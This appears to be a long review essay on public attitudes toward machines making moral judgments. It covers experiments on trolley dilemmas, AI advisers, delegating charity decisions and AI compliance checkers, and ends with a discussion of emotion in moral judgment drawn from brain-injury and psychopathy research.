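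The last two studies looked at what people think a machine would say. In the larger one, 377 people read about James, whose colleagues will all die in an explosion unless he kills one of them at random. They compared four advisors, without knowing which were human. One always recommended the killing and another never did. A third rejected it when it would save five people but recommended it when it would save a thousand. The fourth changed its advice for no good reason, recommending the killing only when James was replaced by Julie.

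After rating the advisors, participants learned that at least one was an AI and guessed which. Nearly half (48.5%) picked the advisor who always recommended the killing, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Participants most often picked the advisor who never recommended it as the human (38.2%). That advisor was also the most trusted, and the erratic one was the least trusted. Participants did not reliably place more trust in the advisor whose recommendations depended on the number of lives than in the one who always recommended killing.

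These results count against the claim that people reject machines for following rules coldly. An advisor that refused to kill one person even to save a thousand was following a rule about as rigidly as possible, yet people trusted it most and it seemed the most human. Advisors that weighed the stakes, which is part of cognitive competence, were trusted less and seemed less human. But most people approve of a rule against killing. They might feel differently about a care robot that enforced visiting hours while a patient was dying.

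The studies also separate two meanings of "expect": predicting that a machine will do something and wanting it to. People predict that a machine will favour the greater good, and were more surprised in Study 2 when an AI didn't, but they may not want it to.

### What language models choose

The prediction does not fit the language models tested in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) well. The researchers gave 12 dilemmas to ChatGPT (GPT-4) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the answers with those of 1,675 Iranian bilinguals from earlier studies. Some had read the dilemmas in Persian and others in a foreign language.

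In a version of the trolley dilemma with three options, both models chose to flip the switch. Of the human participants, 34% chose the switch, 27% chose to push a man in front of the trolley and 39% chose to do nothing. When the only options were to push or not to push, both models chose not to push. Among people, 37% of those who read this dilemma in Persian said they would push, as did 35% in English and 50% in Arabic. The models followed the usual pattern of accepting the switch but not the push, and were less willing to push than many people were.

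Both were also strict about everyday honesty, refusing to keep money from a lost wallet, lie on a CV or meet a judge socially to win a case. Among those who read the last story in English, 48% would have met the judge.

The answers to the hospital dilemmas were more mixed. In the role of a parent, both models chose to take their own son off a ventilator to save five other patients, as did 55.5% of the human participants. Neither chose to move the son to a better hospital if this would infect and kill nurses, although 47% of people did. Both answers could reflect a principle of saving the most lives, but treating everyone's interests equally, or a rule against endangering staff, would explain the second just as well. The models also disagreed about a story in which swerving off the road would kill an elderly woman but save a mother and her children. ChatGPT rated the swerve 3 out of 7 for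 morality and Sonnet rated it 6.

These results are weak evidence about any particular model. Barabadi and colleagues appear to have recorded a single answer to each question, and sometimes had to press a model that declined to choose. The two classic dilemmas are so famous that a model could repeat the most common answer from its training text. The models are also old, and verdicts change between versions. GPT-5 gave the same answers as GPT-4 82.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched its predecessor only 70.6% of the time. Still, the results show that a machine need not be the strict benefit-maximiser people imagine, and that it can reach the usual human verdicts on the trolley and the footbridge without an emotional component added for that purpose.

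### The choice, the manner or the chooser

People seem to object both to certain choices and to a machine doing the choosing. The evidence that they object to how it chooses is weaker.

Objections to the choice are clearest when a machine harms someone as a means to an end, and people also object when humans do this. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) similarly found that people based blame on whether an agent had broken a norm, for both humans and machines. If the choice is the problem, a designer should change what the machine decides, for instance by ruling out certain harms. Giving it emotions would be one way to do that, but an explicit rule or ordinary training might be enough. Myers and Everett warn against going too far to please people, because advice that people like isn't always good. A designer who removed every unpopular recommendation might reduce the machine's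 acceptability, even though more people would accept it.

People trusted the AI less even when it gave the same verdict as the human, so changing the verdict doesn't address their objection to an AI making the choice. A designer could leave the final decision to a person, or publish a long record of the AI's good advice to counter the suspicion that it was right by luck. However, it is unclear how much this objection affects what people do. In four studies for a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how much advice from AI and human advisors persuaded people.

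Myers and Everett cite earlier research in which people distrusted a human utilitarian less if that person said the judgment had been very difficult. In another study they cite, utilitarians lost their disadvantage when they seemed more predictable. A machine would need some emotional competence to express reluctance, but not to make itself predictable by announcing its principles in advance. Both findings are about humans, and people may not believe a machine that says it found a decision hard. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with a chatbot in which conversational style alone was not enough to secure trust.

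People may also judge a machine's choice differently once they remember that somebody programmed it, which complicates the designer's task. Two of the four groups in Chen and Xie's experiment read that the company's engineers had programmed the repair robot. One of these groups judged the robot and the other judged the engineers.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
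|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, with no mention of engineers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Support for the sacrifice fell when the scenario included the engineers. The drops were moderate, and some of the differences from the repairman scenario could be due to chance, but all were in the same direction. Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a sacrifice as a tragic exception but dislike making it a standing policy, much as one of Milford and colleagues' engineers disliked the thought of a whole fleet of cars making the same choice. Or they may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all.

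A designer therefore has at least three standards to choose from: what people would accept from a human at the switch, from a robot at the switch, or from an engineer deciding in advance. A robot designed to copy human choices satisfies only the first. An engineer who has had months to think about the decision can't expect the allowances people make for a repairman who has a few seconds.

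## When do people accept or prefer a machine's moral judgment?

Most participants described so far were judging a decision that somebody else had to make. They weren't responsible for Jason's operation or for the miners on the train, and they lost nothing by rejecting a machine. People are often more willing to use a machine when the decision is their own. They also tend to object less to a machine that enforces rules or gives advice than to one that decides by itself.

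### Handing over a decision of one's own

Hüholt and Szech gave participants a real choice between two charities. If a participant did nothing for 20 seconds, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net to protect one child. The participant could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough for vitamin A supplements for seven children. As in the trolley dilemma, doing nothing helps one person and acting helps several. The researchers made the chosen donation for about one participant in ten, and the choice did not affect participants' pay.

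Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant, whom the researchers would pick at random. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of participants who decided for themselves.

Study 1 had 800 participants, mainly students at a technical university in Germany. Of these, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI, compared with 6.75% when it was another person. In Study 2, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. The gap between AI and human delegates did not depend reliably on country, age, gender or ethnicity. When participants instead had to choose which of two donation vouchers to destroy, about as many delegated to the AI as in the ordinary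 version of the task.

Most people still kept the decision for themselves. The human alternative to the AI here was a stranger with no special knowledge of charities, whereas in Bigman and Gray's stories it was a doctor, a colonel or a parole committee. The same participants might well have preferred a human expert to the AI, but they don't seem to have had a general objection to letting a machine make a moral choice.

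Earlier research found that people delegate unpleasant choices to other humans partly to shift responsibility. In Study 1, 44% of those who delegated to a human said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with only 19% of those who delegated to the AI. The most common reason for delegating to the AI was that it would make a better decision, given by 44% of those who chose the AI and 4% of those who chose a human. Both groups were small, with about 68 people delegating to the AI and 27 to a human.

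Taken at face value, these answers suggest that people who used the AI were less interested in escaping responsibility. Hüholt and Szech suspect that believing the AI would decide better was itself a way to escape it. People would find it hard to explain why a random stranger should choose for them. But few people know how well an AI chooses between charities, so they can easily believe that it chooses well and that delegating is sensible.

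To test this, the researchers made the donation real for half the participants in Study 2 and hypothetical for the rest. All participants, including those who could delegate only to another human, then rated the AI's ability to make such decisions.

| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to the AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Delegated to another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |
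| Rating of AI's ability (1–5), if the AI was the delegate | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rating of AI's ability (1–5), if a human was the delegate | 2.47 | 2.47 |

People rated the AI's ability higher when they had a real donation decision and could hand it to the AI. Assignment was random, so existing attitudes can't easily explain the difference. It fits a self-serving belief, because an honest opinion of the AI's ability should not depend on whether the donation is real. But people may also have thought harder about the AI when they could really use it, and come away more impressed. The effect is small, less than a fifth of a point, and the average rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

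Delegation to a human, by contrast, became less common when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel a duty to decide for themselves if a human is going to decide, but see an AI as a different kind of procedure.

People who delegated also felt less responsible afterwards, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and by another quarter of a point if they delegated to the AI. This is only a correlation, and people who already feel less responsible may be more willing to delegate. But indifference to the choice is unlikely to be the main explanation, because 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy.

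The participants also rated how much an AI can feel, using the same idea of experience as Bigman and Gray. When the AI was the delegate, they gave it 1.83 out of 5 if the donation was real and 1.70 if it was hypothetical. Ratings of its ability to think and plan did not differ reliably. People were therefore delegating to a machine that they generally thought could barely feel. Having a real use for the machine seems to have made them see slightly more feeling in it. This adds to the evidence that people's attitude to a machine also affects how they rate its mind, while step 2 assumes that the ratings affect the attitude.

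### Enforcing rules that somebody else has made

Much of moral life consists of applying rules that people have already agreed on. If a company has promised not to use forced labour, for example, somebody has to check its suppliers. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* reports five experiments by Greg Nyilasy and colleagues on whether people mind an AI doing this kind of work.

In the first experiment, 259 people read about an athletic shoe company. Either an AI called Evalu8 or one of the firm's executives, given the same ethics training, checked whether its production was ethical. People were a little more inclined to buy the shoes if the AI had checked (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). Nyilasy and colleagues found similar differences for milk and T-shirts among students in Australia. The gap was wider for a bank, where the AI scored 5.24 and the human 4.21 on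 a measure that combined willingness to bank there with how appropriate people found the checker's role.

Participants in the bank experiment also suspected the human of ulterior motives more than they suspected the AI (4.36 against 3.02). In a mediation analysis, this difference accounted for part of the AI's advantage. An AI does not want money or status, so people may see less reason for it to overlook a bad supplier.

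However, the human checker in the stories had an obvious motive to cheat. The checker was an executive, and participants read that the firm's profits determined its executives' pay. People might have trusted an independent human inspector as much as they trusted Evalu8.

The fourth experiment, with 601 people, tried to test the explanation directly. Half the participants learned that the checker, human or AI, had previously put financial gain before ethical guidelines. If the AI has an advantage because people suspect it less, that advantage should disappear when both checkers have a bad record. The bad record reduced willingness to buy by more than a point for both, but the AI stayed about 0.3 points ahead with or without it. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that participants still suspected the human more (5.34 against 4.84), so the experiment did not equalize suspicion. Their explanation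 remains possible, but the evidence for it is only correlational.

The fifth experiment, in which participants also explained their preferences in their own words, compared enforcing rules with making them. A clothing company wanted to avoid forced labour, and participants rated whether the AI Evalu8 or a man called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, using a slider from 0 (complete preference for Everett) to 100 (complete preference for the AI). The average was 34.5 when the job was to decide the company's labour standards, and 46.9 when it was to apply outside standards the company had already adopted.

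So people leaned towards the human as a rule-maker but were close to evenly split about who should enforce the rules. These results were less favourable to the AI than those of the earlier experiments, possibly because the story described the financial temptation as the company's, without making Everett an executive who would profit from cheating. Participants were also comparing the two candidates directly for the first time.

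Assumptions about motives may also affect how people respond when a machine judges somebody's conduct. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, written by one of the study's researchers, describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. People are often unsure whether such a refusal is good or bad. When they saw one manager's verdict, they accepted it about as readily from an AI as from a human. When they saw two managers disagree, they preferred the AI only if it approved of the refusal and the human disapproved. They did not prefer the human when the verdicts were reversed.

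The researcher tentatively suggests that a human who approves may seem to be endorsing revenge, while an AI that approves seems more like it is impersonally applying a rule. The experiments did not measure what motives people inferred, and the effect appeared in only one of the pairings, so it needs to be replicated.

*Heartless Rulez!* found that people were more accepting of an AI judge in court if it always gave the same output for the same input, and also if it could understand the feelings and motives of the people involved. These preferences are compatible, because a judge can have no personal stake in a case and still notice that a defendant acted out of fear. People may only want the machine to recognise emotion, without having any of its own.

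*Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* reports that acceptance of AI adjudication varies systematically with what a dispute is about. The researchers expected acceptance to differ between quarrels within personal relationships and disputes about institutional procedure. If acceptance does vary this way, asking whether people accept AI judges in general may not be very informative.

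### A better record than the doctor's

People might accept a cold machine if it made better decisions. Bigman and Gray tested this by asking 201 people whether Dr. Jones or a machine called HealthComp should decide whether to perform a risky spinal operation on a patient named Jason. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% of participants chose HealthComp. That share was 72% when HealthComp's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

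A good record was enough to persuade most of the people who would otherwise have chosen the doctor to choose the machine, and the machine did not have to be given any feelings. Still, 28% chose the doctor, whose decisions turned out badly five times as often as the machine's.

The advantage disappeared when people considered only one decider. In another experiment, each participant read about either HealthComp or Dr. Jones, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and rated how permissible it was for that decider to make the decision. The success rate made no reliable difference. Across both rates, HealthComp scored 2.49 and Dr. Jones 2.94. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored lower than Dr. Jones with a 75% rate (2.63 versus 2.94), although that difference could be due to chance.

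Everyone in this experiment read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, so they had enough information to judge how good HealthComp was. Bigman and Gray think the machine's advantage affects people's judgment only when it is very obvious, as when the two success rates are shown side by side.

Participants in the two experiments also answered different questions. Someone who has to choose who decides for Jason can pick HealthComp as the better of two options and still think it is not really appropriate for a machine to decide. A hospital that asked patients whether a computer should make such decisions might therefore find a lot of opposition, and then find that many of the same patients chose the computer when they saw its results next to the surgeons'.

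Bigman and Gray also tested a smaller role for the machine by offering 100 people three options for Jason's case. Of these, 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 4 chose HealthComp alone. The researchers warn that this small study is relatively inconclusive, and it doesn't show how people would respond to a machine with a better record than the doctor. But the results suggest that many people who would not let a machine decide would still want to know what it recommends.

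### Taking a machine's advice

HealthComp gave Bigman and Gray's participants no reasons for its decision, but a language model can write several paragraphs of argument that people can judge for themselves.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared his answers to 20 questions with those of the language model GPT-4. They gave the model one of his replies as a style example. The newspaper published all 20 questions after the model's release, so the model was unlikely to have learned his answers.

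In a pilot study, 187 business students, online participants and members of a small expert panel of academics and clergy rated the advice without knowing who had written it. On average they found the two sources about equally useful, and when they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The expert panel picked it 55.5% of the time, but with so few experts this could easily be chance.

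The main experiment divided 642 online participants into three groups. The first group saw only the questions, and in 27.4% of cases said they would rather have advice from an AI such as ChatGPT than from a human expert. The second group read advice from both, labeled by source, and chose the AI's 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

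The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may overstate how much reading the advice changed people's minds, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The first group said whose advice they would *prefer to receive*, and the second said which piece of advice was *more useful*. Somebody could find the AI's answer more useful and still want to consult a human. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice is cleaner because only the labels changed. It suggests that knowing the source lowered the share of people who favoured the AI's advice by about seven percentage points, a much smaller effect than the initial preference for humans might suggest.

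There is no sign that GPT-4 did worst on the most emotional questions, although one might expect this if people turn to humans because moral problems involve feelings. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after reading the advice, but according to Meincke and colleagues, these were less emotional than the others. One was about moving unattended beach gear, whereas some of the other dilemmas concerned infidelity. In these four cases, Appiah had also given clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract, and its vagueness may have put people off. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards, and it involves only a few dilemmas.

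Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, also found that people judged a text partly by who or what they thought had written it. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one, and said how much they agreed with it. They guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

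Overall, participants did not prefer human-written justifications, and in particularly difficult moral scenarios they favoured those from language models. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. This could be a bias against AI, or participants may have disliked a justification and therefore guessed that a machine wrote it. Meincke and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by controlling who saw the labels.

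Garcia and colleagues also found that people tended to disagree with arguments about costs and benefits, which often contained words such as "lives" and "save". They suggest people may expect an AI to reason this way. Myers and Everett's participants had the same expectation.

### Does the adviser's reputation matter?

People can find advice useful without changing their minds. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) measured changes in what people thought should be done in everyday situations. In one, a man agrees to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then discovers he could get $300 for it online.

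In the first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom each read advice about six dilemmas. Each person's advice always favoured either the selfish option or the generous one. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than people who read generous advice.

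Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but whether they thought the adviser was Shields or ChatGPT made no reliable difference to how much the advice persuaded them. With 189 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in persuasiveness, but it does show that people can be influenced by an AI they consider less reliable than a human.

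A second study, with 490 people, gave some participants a much stronger reason for distrust. All of them tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI before it advised them on a moral dilemma. During the trial, it gave useful answers to half of them and nonsense to the rest. When one person asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

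On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the sensible version 38 on average and the nonsensical version −33. AdviceAI then gave both groups the same reasonable-sounding moral advice. The group that had seen the nonsense changed their answers about as much as the other group.

People might have been ignoring AdviceAI's reputation because they were weighing its arguments. To test this, Landes and colleagues gave another 663 people a selfish recommendation with ordinary reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. One absurd reason was that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200. The recommendation was no more persuasive with ordinary reasons than with no reasons. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people about seven points towards the generous option.

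Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the AI as long as its advice seemed good enough. This worries them because people who defer are not developing their own moral understanding. But the evidence for deference is a little weaker than it seems, because the version without reasons still restated the dilemma, including that the laptop would sell for $300 online, which is the main reason to break the promise to the uncle. Participants could have been weighing this reason, which they already knew. Either way, they were responding mostly to the recommendation itself and not to their opinion of AdviceAI.

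### Three months with a robot adviser

These online participants had only just met their adviser. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with theirs for three months. During command-and-control exercises, a humanoid robot assisted 41 of the cadets, and a human did the same job for the other 21.

At the end, the cadets considered a hypothetical war with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill about 6 million people, to saving all the soldiers and sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill about 4 million. After choosing, the cadets received a written recommendation from their adviser to minimise the total number of deaths. Of those with the robot adviser, 20 (49%) changed their answer, as did 10 (48%) of those with the human adviser.

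The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

The two advisers' success rates are almost identical, but with only 21 cadets in the human group, the real difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no control group that answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds just because the researchers kept asking. The study is better evidence that a robot can influence people who have known it for a long time than that it is exactly as influential as a human.

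The cadets' written comments show that some of them distrusted the robot, even though it influenced the group. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another described the robot as a program that sees only the end goal. Nobody in the human group questioned whether their adviser was capable of moral reasoning, although one cadet called him an idiot and another could not remember who he was. As a group, the cadets with the robot were still about as likely to change their answers as the others. But the cadets who distrusted the robot may have been the ones who ignored it, so we can't infer that individuals acted against their stated views.

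### Why can people distrust a machine and still rely on it?

Questions about trust concern the adviser, but people deciding whether to follow advice can judge the advice itself. Someone may think a philosopher is more reliable than ChatGPT and still accept ChatGPT's point that a promise to an uncle is worth more than $100. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier version of Garcia and colleagues' work, suggests that people may find an AI's moral judgments persuasive while denying that it is a moral agent. The researchers describe this as a tension, but the two can be consistent, since people sometimes change their moral views after reading a book without thinking the book is a moral agent.

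This may help explain why machines do so badly in Bigman and Gray's stories. CompNet and HealthComp give no reasons, so participants have little to judge except whether a human or a machine is deciding. If a machine offers an argument, or has a visibly better record than a doctor, people can consider that too.

People can also rely on a machine's moral judgment because it is convenient. Hüholt and Szech's participants could avoid a hard choice by delegating it, and they could find this attractive without approving of AI judges in general.

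These findings count against the claim that people will accept a moral machine only if it has feelings. HealthComp's success rate led people to choose it 72% of the time, and Evalu8 did well partly because people suspected it less of self-interest. The weaker claim that feelings matter when a machine has the final say is still plausible. Most of the favourable evidence comes from cases where a person keeps control or the machine applies somebody else's rules. The charity experiments are an exception mainly because people chose to give up control themselves.

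The advice experiments also leave open whether an emotional *manner* matters. GPT-4 was imitating a human columnist, and its replies to troubled readers may have sounded sympathetic. Meincke and colleagues note that they could not separate the quality of the advice from how well the model expressed it. Participants did not need to believe that GPT-4 felt anything to like its advice, but they might have liked it less if it had sounded like CompNet.

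People's willingness to rely on a machine is also poor evidence that they should. AdviceAI lost little or none of its influence after recommending interpretive dance, and most of the cadets who followed their adviser's first recommendation changed their decision again when it recommended the opposite. This makes human oversight less reassuring. The 64 people who wanted Dr. Jones to decide with HealthComp's help presumably expected him to examine its recommendation critically. But if he finds the decision difficult and doesn't want to be responsible for it, he has a reason to think well of HealthComp's judgment and not to examine it too closely. Hüholt and Szech raise the same doubt about keeping a "human in the loop", which works only if that human is willing to disagree with the machine.

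## Does moral judgment require emotion?

Wallach and Allen argued that machines without emotions might judge badly even if everybody were willing to accept them. Their claim touches on an old philosophical dispute about whether moral judgments come from feeling or reason. Since about 2000, psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to make progress on this dispute by studying brain scans, brain injuries and psychopaths.

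### Feeling or reason

Sentimentalists believe that moral judgments rest on feelings such as sympathy, guilt and indignation. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave two famous arguments for this. The first starts from the fact that moral judgments move people to act. Someone who sincerely thinks he ought to return a lost wallet usually feels some pull towards returning it. Reason can tell him whose wallet it is and where she lives, but this information won't move him to return it if he cares about nothing that returning it would achieve. Hume concluded that moral judgments can't come from reason alone. His second argument is that if we examine a deliberate murder, we find motives, actions and a death, but we don't find its wrongness until we notice our own disapproval.

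The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave sentimentalism a modern form in 2001. He argued that a moral judgment usually arrives as a quick, emotionally charged intuition, and that reasoning comes afterwards, mostly to defend it. His best-known evidence is "moral dumbfounding", in which people insist that an act is wrong even after they run out of reasons. Many do this when they read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception and no bad effects. Researchers have also shifted people's judgments by changing their emotions. In one experiment, people condemned behaviour more severely after hypnosis had led them to associate a neutral word with disgust.

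Rationalists think that reason can tell us what is right. Immanuel Kant's test is whether you could will everyone to act on your principle. A man who borrows money on a false promise fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises. He can work this out without feeling sorry for the lender. Rationalists can also point out that sympathy is a poor guide, since we tend to feel more of it for people who are close to us or like us. Correcting this bias seems to require another standard. Kant describes a man whose grief has ended his sympathy for others but who still helps them out of duty. Kant thinks this help has more moral worth than help that comes from a warm temperament.

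The philosopher Jeanette Kennett defended a broadly Kantian view in 2002 by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Some autistic people have great difficulty reading others' feelings but are very conscientious, so she argued that concern for reasons matters more to moral agency than empathy does. A sentimentalist could reply that someone who finds feelings hard to read may still care deeply about them.

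Rationalists can also explain dumbfounding. Most of us can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and we may apply moral rules in the same way. If so, the unconscious rule could produce the judgment, and the emotion could follow from it. Dumbfounding shows that people often lack conscious reasons for their judgments, which is compatible with either view.

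### Brain scans and brain injuries

In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues published a study of people's brain activity as they considered moral dilemmas. The study compared "personal" dilemmas, in which someone harms a victim directly, as in the footbridge case, with "impersonal" ones like the trolley switch. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. This fits Greene's view that emotion explains why fewer people would push the stranger than pull the switch. He thinks slower reasoning favours saving the five.

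However, a brain scan can't show whether the emotion causes the judgment or results from it. To find out, Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is important for social emotions (*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, 2007). These patients had generally normal intelligence, and earlier research suggested that such patients still know social and moral norms. But they showed little guilt or empathy in daily life, and their skin did not respond normally to disturbing pictures. If emotion only follows judgment, they should have judged like everyone else.

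The researchers gave them 50 short scenarios, each ending with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" They compared the answers with those of 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain. The groups did not differ reliably on the scenarios without moral content or on the impersonal dilemmas. In the personal dilemmas, the patients' odds of saying yes were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group.

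The whole difference came from the 13 of the 21 personal dilemmas on which people disagreed, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a group of people. In the other eight, such as whether to abandon a baby because caring for it is a burden, the patients always said no, as almost everyone else did. People without brain damage rated the actions in both sets as about equally emotional. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew. These rules all lead to the same answer in the eight dilemmas, but in the other 13 a rule against harming people conflicts with a rule in favour of saving more of them.

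This is better evidence that emotion affects some judgments than a scan would be. It doesn't show that the patients made worse judgments, because a utilitarian would say they were right about the baby and that emotion misleads the rest of us. It also counts against the idea that *all* moral judgment requires normal emotion, since the patients had severely reduced guilt and empathy but gave ordinary answers to most of the questions.

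Some later evidence supports the emotional explanation. The review *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm, while patients with this kind of damage don't show the response before they endorse it. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were more emotionally aroused than usual and less willing to harm one person to save others.

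However, the damage may do more than blunt emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, apparently out of anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) concludes that a simple explanation based on altered emotional responses doesn't seem viable. But Koenigs and colleagues had already suggested in 2007 that the damage both reduces people's concern for others and makes it harder for them to control their own frustration. The game also involved the patients' own money, whereas the dilemma about smothering a baby was hypothetical.

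Another possibility is that the patients have trouble considering anything that is not in front of them. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of brain injuries, reports that these patients judge attempted and accidental harms mostly by the outcome and neglect what the person intended. If they also fail to picture what will happen to the stranger on the footbridge, that could partly explain why they lack an emotional response. They would then lack some cognitive competence as well as emotional competence.

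### What do psychopaths know?

Psychopaths seem to offer a natural test of sentimentalism, because they have little empathy or remorse but can usually reason. If they understand morality as well as anyone, moral understanding probably does not depend on those emotions.

In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths have trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventions. Most people think that it is worse to hit a waiter than to wear pyjamas to his restaurant, and that hitting him would be wrong even if the restaurant allowed it. But when researchers asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, some answered that it isn't socially acceptable (Nerantzi, 2025, *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*).

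Aharoni and colleagues later told offenders that exactly half the items on a list were moral violations and asked them to sort the list. The more psychopathic offenders did no worse overall, but those who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy did. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that knowing the proportion made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in scores, and an intelligent person can learn how others use the word "moral" without sharing their understanding of it.

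Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave trolley-style dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. The dilemmas came from the set Koenigs and colleagues had used. All three groups were more willing to cause harm in the impersonal dilemmas than in the personal ones, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers concluded that emotion matters less for knowing what is right than for caring about it.

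The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The psychopaths were on average more willing than the healthy men and other offenders to cause harm in 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where it would benefit others, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. The study also asked participants what they *would do*, although its conclusion is about what they think is right. The title of another study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), indicates that the two can differ.

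Larger bodies of evidence suggest that psychopaths' judgments are slightly unusual. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and non-standard moral judgment. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study in which some American participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

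Psychopaths may also reach ordinary moral judgments in a different way. Cima and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which psychopaths gave the same answers as other people, but with less activity in the amygdala, which is involved in fear, and more in an area involved in deliberate reasoning. If so, sentimentalists could be right that most people rely on emotion to make moral judgments, but wrong that nobody could reach similar judgments without normal emotions. This matters for machines, which would have to make moral judgments without normal emotions.

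The alternative route may not cover every case, though. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* points out that someone can condemn pushing a man off a bridge by knowing that physical harm is forbidden, without considering his distress. The study found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about frightening people much more than judgments about physically hurting them. There is a well-known rule against breaking somebody's arm, but to judge whether a remark is a cruel threat or a harmless joke, you have to consider how it will make the other person feel.

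### Would a machine with rules but no emotions be a psychopath?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh discussed this worry in 2010. If morality depends on emotion, robots seem unable to be moral, because they lack consciousness, mental states and feelings. Engineers could at most program them to follow rules. Such robots would be "psychopathic", and so dangerous, because they would know the rules without being full moral agents. He adds that since emotions help people make moral distinctions, we wouldn't want psychopathic robots even in the military. (His own proposal is that robots might only need to *appear* to have emotions.)

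But lacking empathy isn't enough to make a machine a psychopath, since a lift lacks empathy too. Lack of empathy helps explain why a psychopath is willing to cheat someone for money, but not why he wants the money. Hervey Cleckley, who shaped the modern concept of psychopathy, listed extreme egocentrism among its central features, according to *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*. A machine may have no selfish wants. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas makes the related point, in his part of Poulsen and colleagues, that humans sometimes break moral norms out of self-interest, but machines can be built without programming them to do so.

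Psychopaths also have a gap between knowing a rule and acting on it. A simple rule-following machine need not have this gap, because the program that identifies a forbidden action can also block it. The machine doesn't have to care about the rule, since it has no competing desire to overcome. The danger is that the rule is badly written or doesn't cover the case.

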